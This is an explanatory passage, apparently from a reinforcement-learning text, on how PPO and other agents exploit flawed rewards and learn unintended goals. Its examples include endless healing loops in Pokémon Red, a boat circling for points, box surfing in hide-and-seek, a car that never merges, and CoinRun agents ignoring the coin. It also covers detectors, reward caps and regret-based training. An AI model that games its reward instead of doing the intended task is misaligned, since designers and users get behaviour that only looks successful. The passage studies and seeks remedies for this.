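Discounting makes this a less clear case of PPO maximising a badly designed reward. PPO's total reward works out at roughly 2.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, hovering at that rate indefinitely is worth about 250, less than the 300 for finishing, so the discounted return that PPO was trained on favoured finishing for an agent that could do it reliably. Learning to finish was difficult because half-finished attempts usually reduced the agent's reward. An arm that completed its part stopped earning, and the program deducted 0.1 per step until the other arm caught up. In two thirds of the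 cases where one arm got into position, the second never did.

Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu then replaced the dense reward with a potential-based one, which removed the reward for hovering. PPO's success rate fell from 10% to 0%, and SAC's fell from 84% to 54%. The old reward had evidently helped both algorithms learn, even though it also encouraged hovering. Lowering PPO's discount factor to SAC's value of 0.97, which cuts the return from hovering forever to about 83, didn't help either, with a success rate of 4%. One longer run levelled off at a success rate of 15% to 22% by 16 million steps.

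Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu attribute the gap between PPO and SAC to PPO very rarely getting both arms into position and discarding those few successes after several epochs, while SAC could learn from each one many times. This matches the way a first success can fade in Cave. It also fits the equivalence inside GAE, since a potential changes the critic's starting point but doesn't preserve successful episodes. The evidence is limited, because each control used a single seed and the two algorithms had different networks and hand-tuned settings. SAC's 54% does show that the task was learnable with the potential-based reward, so PPO's 0% was not simply due to an impossible reward.

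## Degenerate strategies that collect the reward

Many games offer a small reward that the agent can collect again and again, and a large one that ends the episode. Suppose a loop pays 1 every 10 steps for ever, while finishing the game pays 100 at step 200. The discounted returns are

$$\text{loop} = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}, \qquad \text{finish} = 100\,\gamma^{200}$$

| Discount γ | Looping for ever | Finishing |
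|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 81.9 |

At γ = 0.98 the effective horizon is only 50 steps, so the reward for finishing adds little to the return. At γ = 0.999 that reward keeps nearly all of its value, but so do the rewards from hundreds of steps of looping. Finishing is the better policy only if γ lies between about 0.987 and 0.9987, so raising the discount factor does not always solve the problem.

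A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to loop either. If the game ends after 1,000 steps, γ is 0.999 and the finish is always 200 steps from the loop, an agent that loops for 800 steps and then finishes gets a discounted return of about 92. Finishing at once gives a lower return, and looping until the game ends gives the lowest, at 63.

### Why PPO can settle for the loop

With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth more than looping, but PPO may still learn to loop. An untrained agent is far more likely to complete a 10-step lap by accident than a 200-step route. PPO then makes the lap more likely, and the critic learns that being in the loop is worth about 9.5. Leaving means giving up that 9.5 for a chance at 13.4. If a failed attempt earns nothing, leaving is better only if the agent finishes at least 71% of the time.

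An agent that has never finished is far from that. The few departures from the loop in each batch get negative advantages, so PPO makes them rarer, and soon the batches contain only laps. The critic predicts the returns from those laps well, so their advantages are close to zero and the policy stops changing.

The remedy depends on the discount. At γ = 0.98, better exploration would not help, because looping has the higher discounted return even for an agent that knows the way to the finish. At γ = 0.99, the reward needs no change, but the agent has to experience the finish, for example by starting close to it. As with the mushrooms in Cave, comparing the discounted returns from looping and finishing shows which case applies.

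### Endless healing in Pokémon Red

In the role-playing game Pokémon Red, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and battles with them. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on roughly the first fifth of the game in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*. The player has to beat Brock, the first gym leader, then cross the cave of Mt. Moon to Cerulean City, where the second gym leader, Misty, is. Skilled humans needed about 11,000 steps to reach that city, so the researchers added four rewards along the way.

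| Reward | Amount | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 for each trainer battle or step in the story | Once per event |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new square | Once per square in each episode |
| Level | 0.5 for each level of the party | Only 0.125 per level above a total of 22 |
| Healing | 2.5 for restoring one Pokémon from no health to full | None |

The agents exploited the healing reward, the only reward without a limit. Each set-up had five runs with different seeds, and the worst exploitation occurred when the agent started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur. In Mt. Moon, the agent fought wild bats called Zubats. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed drains the bat's health and restores its own, while the bat's Leech Life does the reverse, so the battle can go on almost endlessly, and Bulbasaur keeps earning the reward by regaining health it has just lost. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to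 a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital, for one more healing reward.

These agents healed 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline agent, which started with the Pokémon Squirtle, and 23 for humans. None of them reached Cerulean City. The reward has the same flaw that led the simulated bicycle to go round in circles, because agents receive reward for gaining health but no penalty for losing it.

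Pleines and colleagues don't report total returns, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of whether farming increased the return. Per episode, the Bulbasaur agents completed about 21 fewer events and visited about 2,000 fewer squares than the baseline, which lowered their reward by about 53 points. They also healed about 387 more times. Leaving aside discounting and the level reward, the extra heals made up for this loss if each restored more than about 5.5% of a Pokémon's health on average. Farming may well have been the better policy under the stated reward.

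Removing the healing reward helped some agents and hurt others.

| Start | Heals per episode | Reached Cerulean City | Reached it without the healing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 13 | 85% | 91% |
| Squirtle, with fast text and no battle animations | 48 | 93% | 73% |
| Charmander | 26 | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 399 | 0% | 26% |
| Agent picks its own Pokémon | 34 | 75% | 45% |

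Without the healing reward, agents almost never went to a Pokémon Center. A player whose whole party faints reappears at the last Center visited, or at home if there was none. The agents' parties fainted eight to ten times per episode, and each time the agents had to walk back from the start of the game. The baseline agents beat Misty in 27% of episodes with the reward and 7% without it. Results varied widely between seeds, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but agents clearly learned something useful from the reward as well as something harmful.

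The random seed also affected whether an agent farmed the reward. In each of three groups (agents with Charmander, agents with a free choice of Pokémon, and agents whose network had memory), at least one run in five fought wild Pokémon near the starting town and had the player's mother heal its own Pokémon. The other runs in each group used the same reward and algorithm, so chance early in training probably decided which runs fell into the loop, as it would in the calculation with γ = 0.99. These agents trained without an entropy bonus because coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.001 had brought no significant improvement.

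#### Too much and too little exploration

Without the navigation reward, agents visited only 35 squares per episode and reached no milestone. With the navigation reward at ten times its normal size, they beat Brock in just 4% of episodes. They used their steps for walking and avoided battles and menus, which take time and reveal no new squares.

These agents had ten times the baseline's incentive to explore, but they visited only about 3,300 squares per episode, compared with the baseline's 4,300. Beating Brock opens up more of the map, and every completed event added 2,048 steps to the episode's initial limit of 10,240. The baseline's behaviour would therefore have collected more of the enlarged navigation reward than the behaviour PPO learned with that reward, at least before discounting. With γ = 0.997, the effective horizon was about 333 steps, so squares that became reachable thousands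 of steps later added almost nothing to the discounted return.

Agents trained without the level reward completed slightly more milestones than the baseline, 4.6 against 4.2, though the difference is within the spread between runs. Their strongest Pokémon reached about the same level, probably because winning battles for the event reward also raises levels. But they kept fewer than two Pokémon on average, instead of three or four, because catching another one no longer earned a reward.

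#### Choosing the nearest Pokémon

When the agent could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander because Charmander was closest, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Choosing a Pokémon immediately earns an event reward and a level reward, and reaching Squirtle takes one more step and Bulbasaur two more.

Discounting explains why such a small difference determined the choice. Delaying an event reward of 2 by one step reduces its discounted value by 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2, but more than 3,000 steps later, so it is worth at most 0.00024 at the moment of choice. The loss from a one-step delay is therefore about 25 times the discounted reward for beating Brock.

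### Penalising loops and button spam

A year later, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) tried to stop such behaviour in *PokeRL* by penalising it directly. They trained PPO on three short parts of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, finding tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. In early tests, agents paced between two squares for small movement rewards or kept pressing the same button, and one learned to open the menu and save the game.

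Mudireddy and Patibandla's final reward included 0.2 times the distance moved. If that term rewards every step, as its description suggests, 200 steps of pacing earn about 36 with their discount factor γ of 0.999, while entering tall grass earns 20. Penalties had to outweigh the reward for pacing. The program subtracted reward when the agent visited a square more than three times, repeated a short pattern of actions, or kept returning to the same area. It also subtracted 0.1 for pressing the A or B button more than three times in a row and a further 0.2 beyond five. They first tried much larger penalties, but these overwhelmed the positive rewards and made training unstable. They also removed the Start and Select buttons.

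The share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% in the 1,000 episodes before the change to 4.7% in the 1,000 after it. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. The program penalised nearly the same counts, so the result mainly shows that PPO learned to avoid the penalties. An agent could still wander uselessly in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

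Task performance would be a better test. The agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60%, and won around half their battles. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no comparable figures for agents without the penalties, so whether the penalties improved play is unknown. The agents trained for only a few hundred thousand steps on each part of the game, on a single computer, and a human had to press a button during some dialogues in testing.

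Mudireddy and Patibandla's patches also added two rewards, one for breaking out of a repetitive pattern and one for using at least four different actions in quick succession. An agent could collect the first by starting a pattern just to break it, and the second by pressing buttons in rotation. They kept both bonuses small and don't report agents doing this, but a larger network trained for longer might.

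### Surfing on boxes in hide-and-seek

Agents can exploit the rules of a simulated world even when the reward matches the aim of the game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used PPO and self-play to train teams of hiders and seekers in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned a reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the play area.

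The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them in place. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort. Agents in the simulator could push themselves forwards even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent that held the box beneath it moved the box too.

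Box surfing is hard to classify as either a strategy or an exploit. It is a good way to find hiders under this world's physics, and Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six stages of strategy. They also list it among the ways in which agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". In another of these exploits, hiders fled the play area behind boxes carried as shields, despite a penalty of 10 for leaving. OpenAI, where the team worked, noted in its account of the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways.

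In one variant of the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that didn't exploit any fault in the physics. Seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected, hiders lost the same amount, and the seekers could not move for the first half of the episode. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in. This protects the food, so the reward matched the stated aim, and the designers were wrong only about how the hiders would achieve it.

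Competition can remove some exploits. Once seekers learned to surf on boxes, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their fort, though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Training rewards an opponent for countering an exploit that lowers its own reward. A single-player game like Pokémon Red has no such opponent, and self-play wouldn't remove a trick that benefits both sides equally.

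### A boat race with no finish

The best-known game example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat race that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

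OpenAI's CoastRunners post appeared seven months before the PPO paper and doesn't name the learning algorithm, so it is a mistake to cite CoastRunners as a failure of PPO. According to OpenAI, the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better policy in undiscounted points, and even perfect exploration would not have removed the incentive to circle.

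Points caused a similar problem in NetHack, a dungeon game that players win by completing a final quest called Ascension. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition for game-playing programs, camped in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of progressing. Score looked like a reasonable substitute for Ascension because a human player's score usually rises on the way there.

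### Is PPO to blame?

A loop that earns more than the intended behaviour is a problem for any algorithm that maximises return. An agent trained with SARSA rode the bicycle in circles, and agents trained with soft actor-critic and other methods have also exploited flawed rewards. Broader evidence comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), which examined 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, including PPO, soft actor-critic and deep Q-learning. The density of the reward and its agreement with the true objective significantly affected how often agents exploited it. The study counted exploits with automated detectors, which can raise false alarms, so the exact frequencies are uncertain.

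PPO itself makes a loop harder to leave, because it soon discards the rare batch in which the agent finished the task. The clearest example so far is the hovering spacecraft, where soft actor-critic outperformed PPO, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The Pokémon studies tested only PPO, so they can't show whether another method would have escaped the healing loop.

Switching algorithms is therefore worth trying only if the intended play has the higher discounted return.

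### Stronger agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine deliberately flawed *proxy rewards*, measured performance by a separate *true reward*, and varied network size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. The training algorithm differed between environments.

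| Environment | Algorithm | Proxies tested | Proxies where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | PPO | 4 | 3 |
| Response to COVID-19 | PPO | 2 | 1 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | IMPALA, another policy-gradient method | 2 | 0 |
| Blood-glucose control | Soft actor-critic | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the people in the stationary car never completed their commute.

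The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Pan and colleagues saw such sudden shifts with four of the nine proxies, all in environments where they used PPO. They didn't compare algorithms within any environment, so this doesn't show that PPO is especially prone to such shifts. Because the shifts are sudden, testing a reward on a small agent can give false reassurance. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards are correlated may not help much either, since in most cases they stayed positively correlated even while the agent exploited the difference between them.

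The results for Riverraid, the one video game, are less clear-cut. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also scored more of the game's points, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. But some agents triggered a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they earned the proxy reward without advancing. The other proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. With that proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

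Pan and colleagues also cite earlier Atari agents that repeated the same actions to keep collecting small rewards in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. In Pong, an agent trained with a reward model that had been trained on human judgements kept hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

### Measuring success and watching the play

The training reward can't show that an agent is exploiting it, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging separate measures of actual task performance. In Pokémon Red, the milestones showed that the Bulbasaur agents were stuck, and the number of heals showed why. Such measures must be independent of what the program rewards or penalises. The loop count in *PokeRL* is a weak measure because it lacks this independence.

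A single measure is rarely enough. In hide-and-seek, the reward can stay level while both sides improve, so Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and how many they locked. Those numbers were ambiguous too, because the distance a box moved doesn't show where it went or what the agents used it for.

Watching a few episodes would quickly reveal the burning boat or the endless Zubat battle. Routine viewing is impractical when episodes last tens of thousands of steps, and Pleines and colleagues considered reviewing thousands of them by hand beyond the scope of their study. A sensible compromise is to watch the episodes with the highest reward and those with unusual event counts, such as hundreds of heals.

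Pan and colleagues tried to detect suspicious behaviour automatically by comparing an agent's action probabilities with those of a *trusted policy*, one that humans had judged acceptable. They measured how often each detector gave a problematic agent a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. The best of three detectors on each of five tasks scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a designer who doesn't know in advance how the agent will cheat can't tell which detector to trust.

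A newer approach is to build test tasks with a known loophole. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) sets the gap between the proxy and the true reward by design, so researchers can measure exactly how much a remedy narrows it. The paper's remedy is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward subject to explicit limits on behaviour. The old difficulty remains in a new form, because the designer now has to think of the right constraints.

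### Capping repeatable rewards

A cap limits how much reward an agent can collect from any one source. In the opening calculation with γ = 0.98, suppose the loop stops giving reward after five laps. Those laps are worth 2.8, and if the finish is 200 steps away from the loop, going there afterwards adds another 0.6. The best policy still detours to the loop for five laps, but then goes to the finish, for a total of 3.5.

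The rewards in Pokémon Red offer some indirect support, since the only reward the agents farmed, the one for healing, had no limit. Pleines and colleagues removed that reward in their tests but didn't try capping it, which might have kept the useful visits to Pokémon Centers. A potential based on the party's health would also have removed the net reward for losing and regaining health.

Limiting how often an agent can collect a reward does not help if the reward is too large relative to the others. The agent could collect the navigation reward only once per square, yet multiplying that reward by ten still ruined its play.

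### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a remedy that doesn't require the designer to foresee the loophole. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in ordinary play. In CoastRunners, for example, points are a fair measure of racing performance when the player is trying to race. The correlation breaks down in situations that ordinary players rarely enter, so the training program can penalise the agent for spending time in them.

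Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R on the states and actions of a trusted policy π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues call a policy trained on the proxy a case of reward hacking if its true return is lower than that of π₀. They proved that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

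Here J is the expected discounted return, rescaled to an average per step, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The *occupancy measure* μ_π gives the discounted share of its time that the policy spends in each state taking each action. The χ² divergence measures how far two such distributions differ:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

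Suppose a trusted player spends 1% of the time in a lagoon and the trained agent spends half its time there, with no other differences. The χ² divergence is about 24. With r = 0.8, the square root is about 3, so the proxy return has to rise by three standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return. If the agent stays close to the trusted player's behaviour, a much smaller gain is enough.

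PPO's clipping doesn't provide this protection. It restrains each update relative to the policy that collected the latest batch. Unlike the trusted policy, which stays fixed, that reference changes with each batch, so many small updates can take the agent from racing to circling.

Comparing the trained policy's action probabilities with those of a fixed, trusted policy can also fail to reveal a loop. Suppose the trusted policy leaves the lagoon with probability 0.1 after each lap and the trained one with probability 0.01. The KL divergence at that decision is only 0.07, but the average stay rises from 10 laps to 100. The extra laps show up directly in the occupancy measure.

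Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the trusted policy. They used its output to estimate how unusual each one was, and subtracted a corresponding penalty from the reward before PPO used it. They tested this method, called ORPO, with five seeds per setting. Three tasks came from the group of simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. A fourth was a small grid world where a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better).

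| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

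Training on the proxy alone gave very poor results in all four tasks. The occupancy penalty prevented this and improved on the trusted policy every time, while the action penalty gave almost no improvement on the pandemic and glucose tasks. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to use the strength the theory suggests, or guess.

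None of these tasks is a commercial video game, but recordings of human play could supply a trusted policy for many games. The 2025 Generals.io agent started from a network trained to imitate such recordings. But a strong penalty keeps the agent close to human habits, and a superhuman player may need to visit positions that humans rarely reach. The occupancy penalty discourages those positions too, because it measures only how unusual they are.

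## Agents that earn the training reward but learn another goal

Capping a reward or keeping the agent's play similar to a trusted player's helps when the reward is wrong. In the version of Cave where a lamp hangs over every exit, the reward is correct, but the trained explorer may still walk to the lamp instead of the exit when they are later put in different places.

If a policy that heads for lamps and one that heads for exits act identically in the training caves, every term in PPO's objective is the same for both. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's design, its starting weights and chance. Training longer on the same caves doesn't help to separate them.

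In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent does well in training, then competently pursues an undesired goal in new situations, even though the designer specified the task correctly.

### CoinRun

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of trained agents that had earned the training reward but learned another goal. The work is better known by the title of its 2022 version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They modified games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and usually trained each PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They used ordinary settings of ε = 0.2, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95.

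In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. For the test, Koch and colleagues put it in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, getting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

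They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent ran past the coin in the test, and 2% was enough to cut these failures to roughly a third. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and an agent that always runs right never touches a moved coin. Ignoring discounting, its average return in training is 1 − α, where α is the share of levels with a moved coin. At α = 0, PPO has nothing to improve. At α = 0.02, reaching every coin raises the average return by only 0.02, but the whole gain comes from the few levels with a moved coin, where reaching it earns 1 and missing it earns 0. Moves that lead to the coin in those levels therefore get large advantages.

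#### The policy and the critic learned different things

Koch and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall at the end.

The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the policy had learned a different goal. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

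This mismatch is possible because the critic affects the policy only through the advantages of recorded moves. In training, the agent never got past the wall, so no advantage discouraged it from running on. Even if the critic had learned the coin's true value, the policy might still not go for the coin.

### Three failures in one level

Suppose a CoinRun level has a coin on a ledge halfway along and an enemy walking back and forth below it. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 1. Three agents fail in this level for different reasons.

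| Failure | What the agent does | Reward it earns | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | Jumps over the enemy, passes the coin and runs to the far wall | 0 | The coin was always at the far right in training |
| Ordinary failure to generalise | Runs into the enemy and dies | 0 | The level looks unfamiliar, so the agent loses its skill |
| Reward exploitation | Jumps over the enemy again and again | High | The designer added 0.1 for every enemy the agent jumps over |

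Langosco and colleagues produced an ordinary failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images. An agent that fails this way scores as badly as one that runs past the coin, so the two failures can't be distinguished by score alone. When Koch and colleagues tested agents with moved coins, they therefore counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin.

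The remedy depends on which failure has occurred. Correcting the reward stops the jumping, but it doesn't help an agent that runs past the coin, because that agent's reward was already correct. Making an agent more skilful can even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues this for agents that plan ahead with a model of their surroundings. A better model should reduce ordinary failures, but an agent with the wrong goal will also plan more competently towards that goal.

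### Mazes, keys and chests

In a maze game, Koch and colleagues always put cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and still went to the top right corner.

In a variant, the agent trained to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so that the reward was not linked to a position. It then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Neither choice is wrong by the training reward, which never distinguished them, but choosing the star would be a failure if the designer wanted an agent that collects gems.

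The third game shows that an agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the reward only imperfectly. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and this delayed the reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

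Koch and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a substitute goal that is simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or reached more often. For example, running right is a simple rule for choosing actions, and an agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't vary each factor separately.

### How much depends on chance and training history

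Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more than 1,000 PPO agents favoured colour or shape. They used a 5-by-5 maze and a later version of the test, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line. One hundred agents differed only in their random seed. Most of these strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green, which suggests that a preference for yellow does not fully explain their choices.

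The agents' choices vary partly because they receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object appears in the red and green channels but not in the blue one, so an agent can find the line using either red or green. Both work equally well in training, and the seed influences which one the network relies on. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice between red and green accounted for only about half of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

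The order of training also affects which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in a maze. Most agents trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. After the second stage, they were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked those features. If both objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. Retraining an agent on a corrected task may therefore leave part of its old goal in place.

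In these experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature a network will follow.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a related network from the same project. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the junction, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so when the cheese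 was nearby.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in eleven of them the high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses this information, they replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

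Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often made the agent walk to a chosen part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. But this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) also found a bias towards the top right corner in a maze-solving network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of Mini and colleagues' network, where many channels correspond to a direction of movement. When the cheese was outside the training region, these channels often indicated the way to the top right rather than to the cheese. Editing the network can redirect an agent, but nobody has yet found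 a single part of it that represents the agent's goal.

### Choosing levels by regret

A more direct remedy is to train on levels where the true goal and the substitute lead to different places. The designer may not know what the substitute is, but such levels have a measurable sign, which is that the agent does much worse than it could. This shortfall is the policy's *regret* in a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\theta) - J(\pi;\theta)$$

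where J is the expected return. An explorer in Cave who always walks to the lamp has a regret of zero if the lamp hangs over the exit. If the lamp hangs elsewhere, the explorer earns 0 instead of 0.55, so the regret is 0.55.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared two training aims. The usual aim is a high average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the intended and substitute goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the levels, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, a policy can pursue the substitute goal in every level and still be within ε of that average.

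The alternative is to minimise the regret in the worst level. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels. A policy that follows the substitute goal can't meet this standard if its regret exceeds ε in even one level.

In practice, a program has to search for high-regret levels during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs with PPO. PLR⊥ stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both programs change only the levels that PPO trains on.

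| Game | Substitute goal | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner game, every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. When the program calculated the highest possible return by solving each maze, ACCEL worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%.

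The remedy fails if the program never encounters a level that separates the goals. PLR⊥ can only repeat levels it has already drawn. When the share of separating levels started at zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals.

It can also fail because regret is hard to estimate. Most games have no program that calculates the best possible return, so in practice the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In Cave, if the explorer has never reached the exit in a level with a moved lamp, both the best and the current return are 0. The estimated regret is then 0 instead of 0.55, and the program discards the level that would be most useful for training. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, where the agent was unlikely to do well by chance in the levels with few chests.

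Finally, the reward has to be correct in the unusual levels, and the designer has to be able to train the agent in them. A designer who overlooked a situation when choosing the levels may also have overlooked it when writing the reward.

### Is "goal" the right word?

Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, whether or not the network represents the goal explicitly. They formalised this by comparing how well a path fits an agent heading for some square with how well it fits a *device*, a fixed rule that responds only to the type of cell in front of it. A path to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while a path showing lost skill had a 7% probability. They constructed these paths themselves, so the results show that the formula works as intended, but not that a trained network has a goal.

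Changing the situation gives stronger evidence of an agent's goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests whether an agent intends an outcome by checking whether it would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. When the coin is placed directly in front of the ordinary CoinRun agent, it still runs to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer heads for the end, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

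Brown and Young provide the best evidence that such preferences are consistent. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and gave each object a score *s* such that

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, a consistency that training did not require.

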